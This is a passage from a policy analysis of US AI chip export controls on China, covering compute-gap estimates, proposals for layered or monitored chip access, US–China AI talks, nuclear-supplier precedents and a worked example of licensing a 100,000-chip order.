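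The argument also depends on someone using the lead to proceed cautiously. In a 2026 essay, Amodei lists chip controls among policies that "preserve optionality" and says such policies are not enough. His "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. But President Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A lead over China also would not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five of them could build models at or near the frontier.

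### How much of a lead chips can provide

The estimated gap in compute between America and China is large. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce 4% as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study suggesting that, if America tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The gap between models looks much smaller. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best Chinese models were at least several months behind. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the lag grew or shrank. Both also come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for the controls.

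A rough calculation shows how a large gap in compute can produce a modest lag. The compute used to train notable systems has doubled about every six months, according to trend figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months. If both countries progress at those rates, then:

lag in months = log₂(compute ratio) ÷ (1/6 + 1/8)

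If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, China would be about 12 months behind, or 9 to 15 months across the confidence interval for algorithmic progress. Each further doubling of the ratio would add only about three and a half months to the lag. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of about 128.

The formula assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest runs and have equally good algorithms. Anthropic expects American algorithms to pull ahead, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and use better models to help with research. Distillation has the opposite effect, since it lets a developer benefit from a rival's compute.

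By the same formula, a lag of 7 to 10 months corresponds to a ratio of between about four and eight. The controls may not have caused all of that lag, since Chinese developers trailed American ones before October 2022 and American companies have more money to spend. But Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad and obtained smuggled ones, so the lag might have been longer if officials had enforced the controls better. To isolate the controls' effect, an analyst would have to know how the same companies would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

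Some of the better evidence comes from Chinese executives. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose the quotation to support its case, but the executive had little reason to exaggerate, because such remarks encourage Washington to keep the controls.

Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important, because an efficient developer would gain even more from a large supply of chips. Anthropic's written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025), calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that chips explain most of the gap, because Washington has little influence over Chinese talent or energy supplies.

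### The case for several layers of control

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around the rules, and developers find ways to do more with fewer chips. Denying a country large training clusters also does little to stop it from using smaller, cheaper models throughout its economy, which can bring large gains even if it never builds the most powerful model.

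Chatham House also criticizes the US government for changing its policy. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten the controls. Companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around these changes.

Its alternative is to "govern through layers". Governments would limit the compute used in training, restrict who can query a powerful model and how much, and check who uses frontier systems through the cloud. A developer might get around one layer but would find it much harder to get around all three. Allies would need to apply them together, because otherwise a developer could move its work to a country that lacked one.

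DeepSeek is a weaker example for this argument than Chatham House suggests. Chatham House credits the company's success to memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the best chips. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which had the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s, and two of its 2026 models contain patterns that match Blackwell chips.

The proposed layers have gaps too. Enforcing a limit on training compute requires measuring training runs. Cloud checks work only where providers cooperate, and restrictions on queries cannot limit an open model that a Chinese company runs on its own machines. For now, these measures could supplement chip controls but not replace them.

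### Access in exchange for monitoring

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress would reward chipmakers for making their products easier to monitor. His proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would have amended an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. The exception let a company in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The proposal would have lowered that limit to 200 in less trusted countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, unless the chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

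To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that its chips met at least one of these conditions:

- BIS and the exporter could regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country.
- The chip would become much less useful for forbidden work, for example because its operating licence expired or its links to other chips slowed down.

It would also have to make tampering expensive or easy to detect. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule was published, and performance restrictions could qualify after ten months.

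The plan has practical advantages. BIS would set the goals, and chipmakers would choose how to meet them and pay for the testing. If the security features failed, buyers still couldn't import more chips than they could before the plan.

The lower limit would hinder smugglers less than it appears to. A buyer who wanted 2,048 H100s would need two front companies at the old limit and 11 at the new one. Burga says a smuggler can set up a shell company for as little as a few thousand dollars, which is trivial compared with the chips' cost of about $51 million. However, investigators would have more companies and shipments to notice.

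Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted strongly encrypted data from the normal export restrictions. Cloud companies widely adopted the standard and advertised it. But customers want encryption to work because it protects their own data, whereas the owner of a chip that reports its location or limits its own speed may want to disable those features.

BIS repealed the exception along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. It could still favour buyers who accept monitoring when it reviews licence applications for the five countries that its new rule singles out. Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a government with physical access to the chips might defeat any built-in protection. His plan could therefore reveal more about data centres where Chinese developers rent chips, but nothing about data centres in China.

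### Chip controls and the US–China dialogue

Chinese officials object to the controls themselves. After BIS announced its rule on rented computing, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Chinese think tank Center for China and Globalization, told a state newspaper that Washington needed to address the problems it had introduced (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

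This argument is strongest for inspections. A government that accepts verification has to let outsiders into some of its most sensitive buildings, and it has little reason to trust inspectors from a country that openly wants to hold back its industry.

So far, the controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). China also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'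 for advancing AI*, 2026). The White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

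VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control. Both governments had planned the dialogue's next exchange for November, but it is unclear from coverage of the summit whether this took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the announced topics includes counting chips or checking training runs.

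Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has a different explanation for the limited progress. According to VOA, he said that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicated talks on cooperation. If he is right, a larger American lead might make talks easier. China refused visits to exported American computers in the 1990s on grounds of sovereignty, so lifting the AI chip controls would not necessarily open its data centres to inspectors.

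### Would denial help a later agreement?

The United States could offer to sell China the chips it now withholds if China accepts inspectors. That offer would have value only while China wants the chips and cannot get them another way. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, although Nvidia had reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its latest quarter.

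Trump has also weakened the offer of chips in exchange for inspections. HeadTopics reports that he told Fox News the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Chinese officials expect to get the chips anyway, they have more reason to wait than to accept inspectors. Some Americans who support denying chips to China might also refuse such a deal, because even well-monitored chips would reduce the American lead.

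Denying chips to China leaves inspectors fewer to count, but a larger share of those that arrive are hidden. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, China's total is equivalent to about 2 million H100s. About 6,500 H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 8 bits. To rule out a training run of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of China's total computing power. The estimated stock of smuggled chips is about a hundred times that margin.

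Denial also gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. Inspectors could count Huawei's chips only if they had access to Chinese factories. An agreement reached after years of denial would start with more hidden chips and more Chinese-made ones. But if the United States had sold chips freely during those years, Chinese developers would have had far more computing power before inspections began.

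Besides chips, the United States could offer China the right to check American training runs, and China might accept inspectors in return. A growing American lead would make that right more valuable to China but give the United States less reason to grant it.

### How nuclear suppliers used export controls

Nuclear exporters have not only denied dangerous goods but also made inspections a condition of sale. Canada did not require international inspections when it agreed in the 1950s to supply India with a research reactor, relying instead on a promise of peaceful use. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful.

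Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines required buyers of listed items to accept safeguards, which are the records, measurements, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to account for nuclear material. In 1992 the group extended this condition to all of a buyer's nuclear activities, with exceptions for the recognised nuclear powers.

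Buyers therefore had something to gain from accepting inspectors. A similar bargain might suit Malaysia or Brazil, which want AI chips and have no obvious reason to hide what their data centres do. It is much less suitable for China. As a recognised nuclear power, China never had to open all its nuclear sites to get supplies, and it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. The nuclear rules are therefore no precedent for persuading a rival great power to accept comprehensive inspections in return for imports.

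Nuclear material is also easier to account for than computation. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out a bomb once about 8 kilograms of plutonium are available. There is no similarly stable threshold for the compute needed for a dangerous model, because that amount falls as algorithms improve. Inspectors can find traces of nuclear material long after someone handled it, whereas a chip normally keeps no record of what it computed. A reactor's supplier also keeps some influence because the reactor needs new fuel, while a chip can run for years without its maker's help.

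Denial also had side effects in the nuclear case. In 1978, under American pressure, France withdrew from a contract to build a plutonium extraction plant in Pakistan. Pakistan was already buying parts abroad for a secret uranium enrichment programme, which it continued at sites closed to international inspectors.

### One order for 100,000 chips

Suppose a data-centre company in South-East Asia wants to buy 100,000 H100s and rent many of them to Chinese customers. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $2.5 billion. They would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, so the site would be hard to hide. A customer using the whole cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

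The company would need an American licence under the November 2026 rule, so BIS could refuse the sale, approve it on written promises, or require monitoring.

| Decision | What the parties learn | What they pay | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | BIS learns who wanted the chips, but not where the customers go next | The seller loses $2.5 billion of sales and the host country loses investment | Customers turn to smuggled chips, Huawei or smaller rented clusters |
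| Sale on paper promises | BIS learns the names of declared customers and their owners | The operator pays for customer checks | A customer completes a forbidden run before anyone notices |
| Sale with monitored use | BIS and the host country learn how much work inspectors could confirm | The operator and customers pay for equipment, repeated computation and delays | A customer deceives the equipment, or inspectors learn trade secrets |

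Denying chips would be effective against the largest training runs. Huawei could not easily fill a refused order, since it probably cannot meet demand in China. To rent 100,000 H100s without a licence under the data-centre control, Chinese companies would need about 133 unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold. But one of those data centres would be enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.

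Written promises would be easy to obtain, but BIS might discover a violation only after the customer had downloaded the trained model. It could then block the operator's next order but could not recover the model. The host government might know no more than BIS about what the customers had trained.

With monitoring, inspectors would have to account for about 94% of the chips' time in any 90-day period to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If they checked the customers' computation by repeating 1% of it, they would need about 1,000 H100s of their own, which would cost about $25 million. That is affordable for a purchase of this size, but the methods are immature. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp tested their power sensors on only one chip.

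Chinese customers might also refuse equipment that an American agency had chosen. Inspectors from the host country or a neutral body might be more acceptable, provided BIS trusted their reports. A customer planning a secret run would probably do it elsewhere, so successful monitoring at this site would provide no information about undeclared chips.

BIS could reduce the risk by approving 10,000 chips first and the rest only if the monitoring worked. A customer that rented all 10,000 would need more than nine months to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, which would give inspectors time to notice. If the operator removed the sensors after the first delivery, BIS could still withhold the other 90,000 chips. However, the operator would have to wait for most of its order and might lose customers in the meantime.
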